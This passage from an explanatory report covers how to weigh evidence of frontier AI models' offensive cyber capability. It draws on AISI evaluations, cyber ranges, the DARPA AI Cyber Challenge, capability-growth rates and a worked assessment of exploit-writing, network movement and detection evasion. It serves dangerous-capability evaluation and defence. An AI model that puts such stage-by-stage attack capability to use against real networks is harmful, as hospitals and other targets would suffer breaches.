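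AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling," and accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI considers the two successes good support for the Critical rating, especially for OpenAI's condition about novel attacks from start to finish. The evidence for that condition is now stronger than in September, and comes from a government body that didn't build the model.

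### What a contest can add

A range tests whether a model can complete many steps in a row, which is much harder than completing one. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and a model had one try at each, it would need a 96% chance of success per step to finish 30% of the time. Real models can retry, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a system that finds two thirds of the planted flaws in a contest could be very far from completing an attack, and its contest score wouldn't measure that gap.

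Contests can be better than ranges at drawing out models' abilities. AISI uses simple agent software in its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over time. The seven 2025 finalists each spent months building a system around the language models. Their $50,000 in model credit for 48 scored challenges came to about $1,040 per challenge, whereas a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The small Palisade contests suggested that the gain from outside entrants can be large if the right people enter.

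Assessors have the advantage in most other ways. They can test a model before its release, switch off its safeguards and repeat the same attack ten times. But a developer that runs its own tests has a financial interest in the results, and it may withhold details that would help attackers. Outsiders can't currently check OpenAI's browser exploit, for example, but anyone can download the code and scoring program from the 2025 final. Contest results are therefore most useful where a developer's private tests found nothing. If an outside team gets a model to do something that the developer's testers couldn't, the developer should doubt its other negative results.

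### How quickly a result ages

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures length by the time a human expert would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds 80% of the time.

DARPA announced the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, 16 months before December 2026. Sixteen months contain 3.4 doublings, and

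2<sup>16/4.7</sup> ≈ 10.6,

so the best models should now manage tasks roughly ten times as long. The systems actually ran in late June 2025. Counting from then gives just over 17 months and a factor of about 13.

These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. AISI found that leaving out any single model moved its estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would make the factor for 16 months between 9 and 15. Results for software tasks from the research group METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, or a factor of 14. AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025, was eight months, which would give a factor of four.

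Even tenfold is probably too low, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the February trend predicted. AISI can't say how much better, because the longest task in this set takes an expert 12 hours and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Only a few of those six have been timed with human experts, so the estimates for long tasks are the least certain.

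When a model becomes able to complete tasks ten times as long, its score on a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing the contest's planted flaws, can rise by much less than tenfold. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A tenfold increase would bring that to a little under three hours, which might be enough to write an exploit for a crash rather than only confirm it.

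Some claims also become outdated faster than others. The 2025 final still shows that software can find real flaws without human help, but its costs and success rates now describe old systems. Claims that systems cannot do something are the least safe to repeat. For example, an assessor should test a current model on the two curl flaws that every finalist failed on before citing that failure.

An assessor worried about criminals also needs to know when open-weight models reach a given capability, because anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Based on that earlier gap, criminals would have had access by spring 2026 to open models about as good as those used in the 2025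 final.

### Attack and defence

A high discovery score is evidence about both attack and defence, because the first to find a flaw could be a maintainer who fixes it or an attacker who exploits it. After discovery, an attacker needs a working exploit and a way to avoid detection, while a defender needs a correct patch and has to install it on every affected machine.

These abilities don't improve together. In Irregular's shorter tests, average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, while success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Someone who saw only the exploitation results would have overestimated Astra's improvement at carrying out a complete attack on a monitored network.

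Defence also includes much more than writing patches. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three areas where AI could help: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating attacks, and responding to them. The AI Cyber Challenge tested part of the first area.

Installing patches is often the slowest part of fixing a flaw. Suppose AI lets a vendor release a fix on the day it learns of a flaw, and lets attackers study that fix and write an exploit in one day. A hospital that takes 30 days to test and install updates is then exposed for 29 days, even though the patch was perfect. A better repair score in a contest wouldn't shorten that period. Similarly, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes AI will help attackers more than defenders because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more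 than defenders*).

The evidence so far is mixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, but that as of early November experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and exploited no new kinds of weakness.

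Today's attackers are therefore doing a lot of damage without the offensive skill that the DARPA contests rewarded most, finding unknown flaws. A model could fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold and still make ordinary break-ins cheaper and more frequent. An assessment limited to zero-days would miss this.

### Weighing one result

An assessor with a contest result and several other kinds of evidence can combine them in five steps.

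1. Describe the harm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.
2. Correct the contest score for what a simple tool could do, for loopholes and for unrealistic targets.
3. Go through the attack stage by stage and set the corrected result beside private tests, ranges, expert trials and real incidents. Keep successes and failures separate, and give a failure little weight unless somebody knows its cause.
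4. Note the date, the model and the safeguards for each piece of evidence.
5. Decide whether the evidence demonstrates the capability, leaves it open or rules it out, and set a date for looking again.

Suppose a contest ends in December 2026, and the winning system uses a public model released in June. Without human help, the system finds 35 of 50 planted flaws in real server software and writes exploits for 18 of them. In a separate event, all seven entrants use the same model and fail to break into a small network with live defenders. The model's developer wants to know whether the model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical.

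The developer chooses a scenario in which a criminal gang without exploit specialists uses the model to spread ransomware through hospitals. It then corrects the score by discounting the 22 of 35 flaws that an ordinary fuzzer also finds, which leaves 13 as evidence of capability beyond ordinary fuzzing. The developer finds from the records that six of the 18 exploits relied on a password that the organisers had left in a file. Nine of the other 12 work only with standard memory protections switched off, so only three would have worked on properly protected servers.

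The developer also has evidence of its own, all from versions of the model without safeguards.

| Stage of the attack | Contest | Other evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 35 of 50, including 13 that a fuzzer missed | Private test: found 8 of 20 recent real flaws | Demonstrated |
| Writing an exploit | 3 against protected servers | Expert trial: took over one hardened server with guidance from two specialists | Demonstrated, but not for "many" systems |
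| Moving through the network | Not tested separately | Range: full takeover in 4 of 10 attempts, no defenders | Demonstrated without defenders |
| Avoiding detection | Seven failures | Private test: evaded detection half the time | Open |
| Causing damage | Not tested | Real incidents: gangs already do this with weaker models | No obstacle |

The seven failures are the only reason for reassurance, so the developer reads their records. In four of them, the model stopped partway through and refused to continue, so those failures don't measure its ability. In the other three, the entrants used the same agent software, which crashed whenever the defenders cut its connection. The seven failures therefore don't show that the model can't beat a live defender.

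The developer can't rule out Critical capability and should apply the stronger safeguards now. The expert trial and the range would probably have led it to the same decision without the contest. The contest does add evidence about autonomy, though. Specialists guided the model in the expert trial, so its success there didn't show what it could do alone, whereas the system in the contest wrote its three exploits without help.

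The next test should run the model against live defenders, with its safeguards off and with agent software that keeps working after a lost connection. The developer should repeat the whole assessment when it has a stronger model or better tools, and within about five months regardless. At AISI's February rate, the length of the tasks models can complete would double in that time.
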